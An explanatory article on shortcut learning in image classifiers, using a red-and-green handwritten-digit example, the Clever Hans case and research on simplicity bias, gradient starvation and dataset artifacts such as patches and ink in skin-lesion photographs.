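# Reliance on color and other single visual cues in learned classifiers: how shortcut learning arises, how to detect it and how to reduce it

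## What a shortcut is, with a worked example in color

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a trained model to base its decisions on an easily learned property of the data that happens to accompany the right answer, instead of the property its designers intended. In image recognition, the shortcut is often color, and sometimes texture, background or the position of an object. Such a model can score very well during development and then fail on data where the shortcut property no longer accompanies the right answer.

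Most of the models in question are image classifiers, programs that take in an image and return one label from a fixed list, such as "zero" or "one". Developers collect a *training set* of correctly labeled images, and an optimization procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program to bring its outputs closer to those labels, so nobody writes the decision rule by hand. *Standard training*, technically called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average error over the training set. To check the result, developers hold back some of the images at random and score the classifier on them. These images come from the same source by the same procedure as the training images, so they form a *matched test set*, which shares any regularity that runs through the training data. A *distribution shift* is a change that makes later images differ systematically from the training images, such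 as a new camera or a new hospital.

### From a horse to neural networks

The problem is older than computers. In the early 1900s a Berlin horse named Hans appeared to read, count and do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* describes the experiments that explained how he did it. When Pfungst showed him number cards, Hans tapped correctly in 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials in which nobody present knew it. Wearing large blinders, he got 89% of 56 questions right when he could see the questioner and 6% of 35 when he could not. Hans was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners made without noticing when the taps reached the right number. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) adds a story about rats that seemed to find their way through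 a maze by subtle differences of color, although rats have crude color vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability vanished once the experimenters controlled for odor. The source is a colleague's recollection from the early 1990s, so the story is better treated as an illustration than as proof. Comparative psychologists call this unintended cue learning. The 2020 paper named the machine version shortcut learning and argued that many separately reported failures of neural networks were cases of it.

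Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. An overfitted rule works on the training images but fails on a matched test set, so ordinary testing catches it, whereas a shortcut works on both. They trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons, using images where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when location no longer matched the category. At least three rules fit the training images: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular account by three of the same authors, points out that location and shape are equally valid solutions to that training problem,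 so there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape.

### One thousand digits

In this example, a dataset contains 1,000 images of handwritten digits, 500 zeros and 500 ones, each in red or green ink. Of these, 475 zeros and 25 ones are red, and the rest are green. The handwriting is poor, so even a good reader who goes by shape identifies only 90% of the digits correctly in each combination of digit and color.

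A *cue* is an image property that can be used to predict the label. Here, shape is the *intended cue*, the one the designer wants the classifier to rely on, and color is an unintended cue. Color's *cue-label agreement*, the share of examples in which it indicates the correct label, is 95%. Color indicates the correct label in the 950 *aligned examples* (red zeros and green ones) and the wrong label in the 50 *conflict examples* (green zeros and red ones). A *group* is all examples that share a label and a value of the unintended cue, so this dataset has four groups, one of which is red zeros. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when an unintended cue stops matching the label.

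In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's *predictivity*, how well it predicts the label in the training data, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. In this example, color has a predictivity of 95% and shape, as far as anyone can read it, 90%. Color is very likely more available too, since a few pixels are enough to identify the ink, while identifying a shape requires comparing many pixels.

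The color-only rule labels red digits "zero" and green digits "one". The shape-only rule uses only the digit's shape. The balanced test in the table has equal numbers of digits from all four groups.

| Test images | Color-only rule | Shape-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| Matched test set | 95% | 90% |
| Balanced test set | 50% | 90% |
| Conflict examples only | 0% | 90% |

The color rule's accuracy on any dataset equals the share of examples in which color matches the label. The rule therefore remains more accurate than the competing rule until a distribution shift lowers that share below 90%.

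An engineer who builds both classifiers and keeps the one that scores better on held-back images will almost always keep the color rule. On 1,000 matched test images, the expected gap of 5 points has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and a larger test makes the choice more certain. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) warns that results will not reveal this problem if the training, development and evaluation data all come from one original dataset.

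Average accuracy stays high despite the failure because the conflict groups are small. Green zeros and red ones each make up 2.5% of the data, so a rule that gets all of them wrong loses only 5 percentage points of accuracy. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, regardless of that group's size. It is 0% for the color rule and 90% for the shape rule. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) expresses the contrast in terms of loss, the numerical penalty for errors: standard training minimizes the average of the group losses, weighted by how common each group is, whereas training with a worst-group objective minimizes the largest group loss.

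Real networks rarely follow either pure rule, but the gap is still large. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds, placing most birds on the matching background. A network with standard training reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on its worst group. It had fitted the training images of every group perfectly, so worst-group accuracy reveals the problem only when measured on held-out images.

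Two kinds of test manipulate the cue directly. A *cue-conflict test* uses images in which two cues point to different labels and records which one the model follows. In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, standard networks label a cat with the skin texture of an elephant as an elephant. A *suppression test* removes or weakens one cue and measures how much accuracy drops. Turning all the digits gray would reduce the color rule's accuracy from 95% to about 50%, which is chance level, but would not affect the shape rule's accuracy.

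Pfungst's blinders were a suppression test, and his early attempts with them show how such a test can mislead. The first pair was too small, so in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans answered 72% of those trials correctly, compared with 24% of the 25 trials in which the questioner was certainly out of sight. Hans's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had counted doubtful trials as trials without sight. Pooling the two groups that way gives Hans a score of about 53%, which wrongly suggests that he could often answer correctly without any visual cue.

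### The best combined rule also follows color

A competent learner would use both cues, and one might hope that shape would then rescue the conflict examples. It does not.

Suppose the ink is red and the shape looks like a one. Red ink appears on 95% of zeros and 5% of ones, so color favors zero by 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 to 1. A shape that looks like a one turns up for 90% of ones and 10% of zeros, so shape favors one by 0.90 / 0.10, or 9 to 1. Zeros and ones are equally common. The two readings also err independently given the label, which is what it means for shape to be equally legible in all four groups. Under those conditions Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence, allows one to set the odds directly against each other:

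19 / 9 ≈ 2.1 to 1 in favor of zero, or a probability of 68%.

Green ink on a shape that looks like a zero gives the same odds in favor of a one. The most accurate rule therefore follows color whenever the two readings disagree, so it gives the same answer as the color-only rule on every image. Among 1,000 matched images, the readings disagree on about 140. Color is right in 95 of these and shape in 45, so following shape instead would give 50 fewer correct answers.

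The shape reading still affects confidence, raising the odds to 171 to 1 when it agrees with the color. Extracting shape can therefore improve a network's probabilities even if shape never decides the answer. For this reason, finding shape information inside a network is not enough to show that the network classifies by shape.

So on data like these, using the shortcut is statistically correct, and better optimization will not remove it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression models, which implies that relying on a spurious correlation can improve performance on data like the training data. Hermann and colleagues account for this by subtracting the statistically optimal classifier's reliance on a cue from the network's and counting only the excess as "shortcut bias". By that measure, a network that relied on color for every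 digit would show no bias. Networks often rely on easy cues more than the statistics justify, but the shortcut in this example would arise even without that tendency.

The result depends on the numbers. If the handwriting were neater and legible 97% of the time, shape would carry odds of about 32 to 1 and the best rule would follow shape. If every zero were red, every one green and every shape perfectly legible, the color rule and the shape rule would both score 100%, and nothing in the training set would favor one over the other. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this underspecification and concludes that the missing information has to come from outside the training set, for instance from some examples in which color and shape vary separately.

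### Is color legitimate evidence?

The 1,000 images alone can't determine whether a classifier should rely on color. Someone has to decide that before any test, because the same drop in accuracy when color is removed indicates a defect in one application and sound use of color in another.

Formal definitions still require this decision. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious if it carries information about the target, beyond what the core feature provides, during training but not during deployment. Ink color in the digit example fits this definition. When the shape looks like a one, the chance that the digit is really a zero is 10%. In the training data, red ink raises that chance to 68% and green ink lowers it to 0.6%, while in balanced data it stays at 10% for both colors. But applying the definition requires predicting that the deployment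 data will be balanced.

The strength of a correlation also doesn't determine whether it is spurious. Ye and colleagues describe a spurious attribute as non-predictive of the label, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) argues that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. The digits support this argument, since their color predicts the label better than their legible shape does. According to the survey, whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. The background is spurious when the task is to sort birds by their bodies, but relevant when the task is to sort them by habitat, in which case the body is spurious.

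*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified formal definition. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) coded 287 papers by the reason given for calling a correlation spurious, allowing more than one reason per paper. Failure to generalize came up in 44%, irrelevance to the task in 36%, potential harm in 28% and unlikeness to human judgment in 18%. Only 4% relied on the textbook statistical meaning, a correlation that is not causal. That meaning would be a poor guide, because a correlation that is not causal can still be useful for prediction. Bell and Wang observe that tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so one can predict the other quite well even though neither causes the other.

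A more practical test is to ask whether the answer should change if only the color changed. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) give a formal version of this test. Let Z be the property in doubt and X(z) the input as it would have been had Z taken the value z, with all else fixed. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if its output is the same for every such version of the input, so that f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for any two values z and z′. This condition describes how a model behaves, but on their account the analyst must judge for each problem whether the model should behave that way.

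In the digit example, a red zero recolored green is still a zero, so a classifier that changes its answer is wrong. But if a picture of a banana is changed from green to yellow with its outline unchanged, a classifier that grades ripeness should change its answer. Painting a real banana yellow would not ripen it, because color is an effect of ripening and not its cause. The classifier's task, however, is to give the answer the image supports, and color is good evidence of ripeness in ordinary fruit.

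In stained tissue slides, color can be either legitimate evidence or a shortcut. Laboratories stain tissue so that different structures take on different colors, and pathologists rightly use those contrasts in diagnosis. But a slide's overall tint also varies with the batch of dye and the scanner, so a slightly pinker slide should get the same diagnosis. A suppression test that turned the slides gray would remove both the contrasts and the tint, so a drop in accuracy would not show which of them the classifier had used.

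## Why networks often learn color before shape

In the digit example, color predicted the label better than shape did, so even an ideal learner would have relied on it. In many controlled experiments, networks still rely on color when both cues predict the label equally well, or when shape predicts it slightly better. This happens because of how easily a network can extract each cue and how training adjusts the network step by step. Both factors help roughly predict which cue a given network will use.

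### Four perfect cues, three architectures

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) compared four cues on equal terms. They started from DSprites, a collection of small images of simple figures such as squares and ellipses on a black background, and added color. For training, they kept only images in which color, shape, scale (the figure's size) and orientation all indicated the same one of three labels. For example, every image with the first label might show a small red square at one particular angle. Any one of the four cues was therefore enough to label every training image correctly.

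The test images contained every combination of the four cues. The researchers scored the same predictions four times, each time using a different cue to define the correct label. A network that follows only color scores 100% when color defines the correct label and 33.3% (chance) when any other cue does.

The researchers trained a plain feed-forward network, a ResNet-20 (a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters) and a Vision Transformer (which cuts the image into patches and relates them). All three scored near 100% for color. The feed-forward network and the transformer were at chance on everything else, while the ResNet-20 also learned a little about scale, less about shape and least about orientation. Ten runs from different random starting weights gave much the same ranking. When the researchers removed color from the available cues, the networks favored scale.

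Their explanation is based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. No algorithm can calculate this in general, so as a proxy they labeled the images by one cue at a time and looked for the smallest version of the ResNet-20 that could fit those labels with less than 1% training error.

| Cue that sets the labels | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Color | about 1,200 |
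| Scale | about 4,600 |
| Shape | about 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

No network they tried was large enough to fit orientation. The ranking matches the order in which the ResNet-20 used the cues.

In earlier theoretical work, the probability that a network with randomly set parameters computes a function f is at most about 2^(−aK(f) + b), where K(f) is the function's complexity, a is a positive constant and b is another constant. Simple functions can therefore occupy far more of the space of possible parameter settings than complex ones. If they do, training is more likely to end at a setting that classifies by color than at one that classifies by orientation.

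To check this, Scimeca and colleagues measured *basins of attraction*, the regions of starting parameters from which training leads to a given kind of solution. They first trained networks to follow one cue, using images with every combination of cues and labels set by the chosen cue. Then they shifted the parameters by a random amount and retrained the networks on the images where all the cues agree. Networks that had followed color returned to it even after large shifts, while those that had followed shape, scale or orientation moved toward color as the shift grew. They also traced a path of near-zero training error from a color solution to an orientation solution, and the networks along it followed color until close to the orientation end.

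The basins are good evidence that color solutions are plentiful. The complexity account is less secure, because the basins shrink in the order color, shape, scale, orientation, whereas the parameter counts put scale before shape. The probability formula also gives only an upper limit, and it applies to random parameters rather than trained ones. Flat, vivid colors on black are about as easy as a color cue can get. On photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label, the same kinds of network relied most on ethnicity, but no cue dominated. Those three cues together did not account for the networks' perfect accuracy on matched images, so the networks were probably using another cue that nobody had labeled.

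### What an untrained network already makes easy

Part of color's advantage exists before training starts. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images from ten shapes, ten textures and ten colors, and passed them through two convolutional networks with random weights. They then fitted a linear classifier to the outputs of the upper layers, a procedure called *decoding*, to see which properties it could recover. The classifier recovered color perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and from ResNet-50. It recovered shape less accurately and texture least accurately. A likely reason is that every filter, even a random one, computes a weighted sum of red, green and blue values. Averaging these sums over an area preserves color but blurs the spatial arrangement.

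The researchers then trained networks on images in which color and shape both predicted the label perfectly. After training, color was almost perfectly decodable. Shape was much less so, and in some layers of AlexNet it was harder to decode than before training, so training had removed some of the network's initial shape information. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was easier to decode after training. In both cases, the cue that was easier to decode after training had also been easier to decode from the untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen suggest examining untrained networks to predict which cues a model might use, since this takes little compute.

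A network may not use all the information it contains, so the researchers measured use in a separate experiment without images. Each input was a string of 32 zeros and ones. The first half carried an easy cue that a weighted sum can extract. The second half carried a difficult cue based on exclusive-or, which depends on whether digits differ, so no single digit helps predict the label. The difficult cue was right 90% of the time. The researchers raised the easy cue's accuracy from 50%, and by 80% the network already relied more on the easy cue. If the two cues err independently, the best rule follows the 90% cue whenever they disagree, so the network lost accuracy even on data like its training data. The network was small and had only 256 training examples, which may have made the difficult cue especially hard to learn.

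### How much availability can outweigh predictivity

Hermann and colleagues varied predictivity and availability separately. Each example has two hidden values, one for the core cue and one for the potential shortcut. Each value comes from a bell curve centered above zero for one label and below zero for the other. The distance between the centers sets the cue's predictivity. The researchers then multiply each value by a chosen factor and spread it over 100 input numbers along its own random direction. A larger factor raises the cue's availability by making its signal bigger, without making the cue more informative.

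They trained networks on 3,200 examples and probed them on a grid of 900 combinations of the two values. When both cues were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the one with the larger amplification factor. With a large enough factor, they relied more on a cue even when it was less predictive. For example, a shortcut bias appeared when the core cue was 90% predictive and the shortcut was 85% predictive but amplified 64 times as much. In one case the bias was 0.53 on a scale from −1 to +1. Deeper networks showed a larger bias. Networks with only linear units showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

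In an image version, each picture held a circle and a square, and the color of each object carried one cue. Both cues were therefore colors, and only the objects' sizes differed. A ResNet-18 relied more on the larger object. When the shortcut object covered four times the area of the other, the network relied more on the shortcut even where it was less predictive. Color as such therefore has no special status, and the amount of the image that carries a cue also matters.

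Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in the Waterbirds photographs. They kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and made the background more predictive. Accuracy on images where the bird and background conflicted fell much further than an optimal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background or removing the background's color each restored some of the accuracy.

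They also derived a rule for a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product aμ, where a is the amplification and μ is the distance of the bell curve's center from zero, in standard deviations. A 90% cue has μ = 1.28 and an 85% cue has μ = 1.04, so the weaker cue would overtake at an amplification of only 1.28 / 1.04 ≈ 1.24. This figure is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its exact size, because the derivation assumes very little scatter within each class, while cues that are right only 85% or 90% of the time need classes that overlap a good deal.

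### Simplicity bias

A feature's availability depends on amplification and also on the form of the rule a network has to learn to use it. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training to arrive at simple rules. For a long time, researchers mentioned it mostly as a virtue, since it helps explain why very large networks do not simply memorize. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines simplicity precisely and shows the harm this bias can do. It measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. Separating white swans from bears by color takes roughly one straight cut, which fails only on polar bears, while separating them by shape takes a far more intricate boundary.

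Their simplest artificial dataset illustrates the mechanism. Two inputs each predict the label perfectly, and the rest are noise. The first is −1 for one label and +1 for the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. The second is 0 for one label and either −1 or +1 for the other, so the classes form three alternating slabs and separating them takes two thresholds.

At the start the weights are small and random. Increasing the weight on the first, simple input helps with nearly every example, so the corrections from different examples add up. On the second input, the slab, examples at −1 and +1 push the weight in opposite directions, so their corrections largely cancel. The first weight therefore grows, and soon every example is classified correctly with some margin. The loss function in this analysis then produces no further corrections, so learning stops before the network has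 begun to use the slab input. Shah and colleagues proved that in a network with one hidden layer, the weight on the simple input ends up larger than the slab weight by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs, while the slab weight stays near its starting value.

They then stacked two pictures in one image, with either a handwritten zero above a car or a handwritten one above a truck. Four standard convolutional networks learned to classify these images perfectly. Randomly swapping the lower halves had no effect on the networks' outputs, while swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The networks could have used the lower half, since one of the architectures reached 95.4% accuracy on the cars and trucks alone. Shape was the easy cue in this experiment, because a centered zero is easier to tell from a one than a car is from a truck. Whether a network neglects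 shape therefore depends on which other cues are available.

Networks also relied on a simple input when more complex ones were more predictive. In another artificial dataset, a simple input was right for 95% of examples, and many seven-slab inputs were each right for all of them. Networks trained on the full dataset used only the simple input and reached about 95% accuracy on new data. After the researchers removed that input, the same networks reached 100%. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help, and combining several independently trained networks still left the complex inputs unused. These are extreme results from data built to isolate the effect. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations relied on partly synthetic datasets because the field lacked a general, rigorous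 definition of a feature. They supply one for networks with one hidden layer.

### Gradient starvation

A network that learns the easy cue first may not learn the harder one afterward, because of *gradient starvation*. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which described how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed it into a general account in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

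For each training image, the gradient gives the direction and size of the correction to each weight, and it shrinks as the network's output approaches the correct label. Once an easy cue such as color has brought the output close to the label, the image produces almost no further correction. The network then learns little from that image about a harder cue such as shape, even though the cue is still present.

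Pezeshki and colleagues illustrated this with points on a plane in two interlocking crescents. When the crescents overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the crescents slightly farther apart, just enough for a straight line to separate them, the network stopped using the vertical coordinate and its boundary passed very close to the points. Longer training, dropout, weight decay, a different optimizer and a different architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary.

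Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger weakens the trained network's response to feature 2. Formally, dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0, where z₂* is that response and s₁ is the strength of feature 1. "Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" proves that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength in a very wide network trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. As Hermann and colleagues note, strength in this sense combines predictivity with availability, so the theorem does not show which of the two is responsible in a given dataset.

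### Two weights, trained from zero

A model with only two weights shows how lopsided the outcome can be. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let each image consist of two numbers, x_c = 3y for color and x_s = y for shape. Both cues are perfect, but color's signal is three times as strong. The score is w_c x_c + w_s x_s, and its sign gives the predicted label. The *margin* m = 3w_c + w_s says how far an image lies on the correct side. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is log(1 + e^(−m)). Both weights start at zero, and gradient descent in very small steps changes them at these rates:

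dw_c/dt = 3 / (1 + e^m)  and  dw_s/dt = 1 / (1 + e^m).

Color's weight grows three times as fast as shape's at every moment, so it is always three times as large. It also multiplies an input three times as strong, so color contributes 3 × 3 = 9 times as much to the score as shape, or 90% of the total. In general, the ratio of contributions is the square of the ratio of signal strengths.

The shared factor 1 / (1 + e^m) starts at one half and shrinks toward zero as the margin m grows, whichever cue produced the margin, so learning color also slows the learning of shape. Solving the equations gives m + e^m − 1 = 10t, which yields the values below. The last column shows how much shape would contribute after the same training time if color were absent.

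| Time t | Margin | From color | From shape | Shape's gradient, compared with the start | From shape, trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 54% | 0.13 |
| 2.2 | 3 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 9.5% | 0.86 |
| 15.2 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.3% | 2.6 |

By the last row, the model has learned only about a fifth as much about shape as it would have without color. When the two cues conflict, color contributes 4.5 toward one label and shape contributes 0.5 toward the other, so the model follows color with 98% confidence. If the image is gray, x_c is zero and shape's 0.5 is still enough to give the correct label. In this noiseless model, accuracy would therefore not drop in a suppression test, but the model would follow color on every example in a cue-conflict test.

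The nine-to-one split comes from the signal strengths, while starvation accounts for shape's slow progress in absolute terms. Training the model from zero with squared error, which stops at a margin of 1, would produce the same split, with 0.9 from color and 0.1 from shape. The example only illustrates the theorem, because the formal treatment counts two inputs that always agree as a single feature.

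### Why linear models can look unbiased

This two-weight model is linear, and Hermann and colleagues found little shortcut bias in linear models. The results are compatible because the cues in their experiments were noisy and sometimes disagreed. When the classes overlap, the logistic loss has one best pair of weights. Tripling the color input then makes its best weight a third as large, so its contribution to the score stays the same. In the two-weight model the cues never disagree, so infinitely many pairs of weights classify every image correctly, and the path that training takes from zero determines which pair the model learns.

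Their theorem on linear networks counts a network as unbiased even when the two cues have unequal shares in the learned function. The theorem assumes very little scatter within each class, which brings it close to the two-weight setting, and the function it assigns to a linear network weights each cue by a²μ. For equally predictive cues with amplifications of 3 and 1, the ratio is again nine to one. The theorem counts a network as unbiased if rescaling one cue at the class centers changes only the overall size of the learned function. A linear network meets this condition because it has only one function to learn under these assumptions, so only the size can change.

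Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, object to the small-scatter assumption because real images scatter widely around their class averages. NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how a training step on one image changes a network's output on another. Each eigenfunction of this kernel is a pattern of outputs, which the network learns at a speed set by the eigenvalue λ. The remaining error in that pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time. For linear networks on clustered data, they show that patterns belonging to the largest clusters have the largest eigenvalues. When most zeros are red and most ones are green, the largest clusters are the red zeros and the green ones, so the network learns color early.

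The advantage persists after training has converged. For clusters whose average images are at right angles to one another, the trained linear network gives cluster k a weight of size

π_k‖μ_k‖ / (V + π_k‖μ_k‖²),

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, ‖μ_k‖ the length of its average image and V the average variance within clusters. Take one cluster with 47.5% of the data and another with 2.5%, the sizes of the red-zero and green-zero groups, and let both average images have length 1. If V is 0.1, the weights are 0.83 and 0.20. If V is zero, both weights are 1 and group size stops mattering.

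Lim and colleagues use this to argue against the view that shortcuts come mainly from cross-entropy's constant push for larger margins. A penalty on large outputs limits the margin, and they prove that as the penalty grows, the linear network's solution approaches the squared-error solution, which still favors the large clusters. The nine-to-one split under squared error in the two-weight model supports the same conclusion. However, their formula describes the best linear fit to the data, so some of the reliance it predicts is statistically justified, and Hermann and colleagues would not count that part as bias.

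They also report that in a ResNet-18 trained on real photographs, shortcut labels align with the leading eigenfunctions better than the true labels do. They found those labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so this result is consistent with the theory but does not independently test it. The evidence is cleaner for handwritten digits with a small patch in the corner as the shortcut. Enlarging the patch from 1 to 7 pixels across raised its measured availability, which agrees with the earlier finding about object size.

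### Color first, digits later

Under all of these accounts, a network can keep learning after it has picked up color. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* describes a network trained to separate handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, using colored images in which color matched the label 90% of the time. The network picked up color quickly, and the digit category became dominant only later.

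According to the paper, networks learn color before shape because they first learn the directions in which images differ most. Color accounted for 25.43% of the variance between images and digit category for 16.61%. The real gap is much wider, because nearly all of the variance attributed to category also comes from color. With 90% of each category in one color, the two categories differ in average color as well. That difference alone would make category account for about 0.8² × 25.43%, or 16.3%, of the variance.

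The paper's central argument is that whether a network later relies on the core cue or the shortcut depends on how it is trained. The paper models each training image as a player in a game, whose strategy is to push the network toward one cue or the other. Strategies that reduce the loss more become more common. Under the paper's assumptions, training on the whole dataset at each step settles on the shortcut strategy, while training on small random batches settles on the core strategy. The experimental results are in the same direction. Smaller batches reduced shortcut bias, and adding random noise to the images increased it.

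There is little support for the stronger claim. The theory assumes that separate parts of the network handle the two cues and that their updates barely interfere with each other. In the experiment comparing batch sizes, accuracy on matched data was 97.10% when each update used the full dataset and 98.06% with batches of 128. A rule based only on color would score about 90% on that data, so both networks had learned a good deal about digits. Most studies that find color reliance also use small batches, so small batches do not reliably prevent it.

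### Networks that followed shape

Two studies found the opposite preference. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) borrowed a test that psychologists use with children, who tend to extend a new word to objects of the same shape. They used an Inception network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They showed it an object, such as a silver tuning fork, along with one that matched its shape (a black tuning fork) and one that matched its color (a silver guitar capo). The network's choice was the match whose activity in the last layer was more similar to the first object's.

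The network chose the shape match in 68% of cases on a set of photographs from a psychology laboratory and in 97% on a set of product-style images from the web. The sets had only 50 and 30 triples, and the laboratory triples were just 10 combinations of objects repeated on five backgrounds. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights varied greatly in how strongly they favored shape, although they classified ImageNet almost equally well. The test measures which cue a network favors when shape and color conflict, not how much accuracy an ImageNet network would lose without color.

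Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, also controlled the training data. They generated colored polygons, named them by shape and varied color and texture at random. They tested a small convolutional network on objects with new shapes, colors and textures, and again counted the object that produced the most similar internal activity as the network's choice. Before training, the network picked the color match 42% of the time, the shape match 38% and the texture match 20%. After training on just six examples of each of eight shapes, it picked the shape match 75% of the time.

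When the objects were named by color instead of shape, the network acquired a color bias, and it needed less data to do so than to acquire a shape bias. This is expected if color is more available to the network than shape. Color slowed the learning of shape but did not prevent it, because color did not predict the names when objects were named by shape.

Even the untrained network's slight lean toward color depended on how the images presented texture. The researchers had put texture in a separate input channel, and they note that an untrained network favored shape when texture was drawn over the color in the ordinary way. The method of testing also affects which cue networks appear to prefer. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, revisited the finding that ImageNet networks classify by texture over shape,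 and found a preference for shape under conditions closer to those in studies of children. In the original images, texture also filled the background, and networks classified more by shape as Tartaglini and colleagues faded that background texture.

### What decides between the two outcomes

Whether a network learns color or shape depends first on its training data. Networks relied on color when Scimeca and colleagues trained them on images where color perfectly predicted the label, and on shape when Feinman and Lake used images where color did not predict it. ImageNet is probably closer to the second case for many of its categories, since cars and chairs come in many colors, though Ritter and colleagues did not measure this.

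When color predicts the label, a network is most likely to learn it first if the color is distinct and fills large, uniform areas of the image, especially if the intended cue is small or takes a complicated rule to recognize. A faint tint in one corner is less likely to be learned first. Decoding both cues from an untrained copy of the network gives a first indication of which one it will favor.

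Architecture and training settings mostly change how strongly a network relies on the easy cue. Color came first in all three architectures that Scimeca and colleagues tested, but only the ResNet-20 retained some use of the other cues. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) planted position and brightness cues. Convolutional networks at low learning rates were less likely to depend on these cues entirely, while Vision Transformers, particularly those without information about where each patch lies, made almost no use of the real content.

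For the thousand digits, predictivity and availability both favor color, so a network will very likely follow it. If the designer recolors some digits so that color agrees with the label only 85% of the time, shape becomes the better predictor at 90%, and the best rule combining the two cues follows shape. A network may still follow color, as Hermann and Lampinen's networks followed an easy cue that was 80% predictive over a difficult one that was 90% predictive. At 50% agreement, color carries no information about the label, and the network should follow shape. The theory gives no dependable threshold between 85% and 50% at which a network will switch from color to shape. Ritter and colleagues also found variation between identical networks, so a result for one trained network may not hold for the next.

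## How color and other cues get into a dataset, and how to find them before training

A network can learn a color shortcut only if color predicts the label in its training images, so developers can partly diagnose the problem before training. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* divides spurious correlations by origin. Some exist in the world, as when waterbirds spend more time near water, and others arise only from how people collected the images. Most well-documented medical cases are of the second kind, and collecting more images in the same way doesn't remove the correlation.

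### Objects that people put in the picture

The archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) is a large public collection of skin-lesion photographs, some of which show a large colored patch beside the lesion. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020) reported such patches in about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2022), Nauta, Walsh and colleagues trained a standard convolutional network on ISIC images, then pasted patches into pictures of malignant lesions. With the patches added, the network misdiagnosed significantly more of these lesions as benign.

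Every lesion beside a patch in the archive is benign, but the absence of a patch is little evidence either way. The patients at risk are those with a malignant lesion beside a patch. The archive contains no such images, so a test set drawn from it can't reveal the problem.

Surgical ink has the opposite effect, because doctors tend to mark the lesions that worry them. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* mentions a system that produced 40% more false positives when clinicians' markings were visible. The article doesn't name the study, but the figure very likely comes from Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*. They tested a melanoma classifier on 107 benign moles with and without ink. It wrongly flagged 15.9% of the unmarked moles and 54.2% of the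 marked ones, so false positives rose by 38 percentage points and more than tripled.

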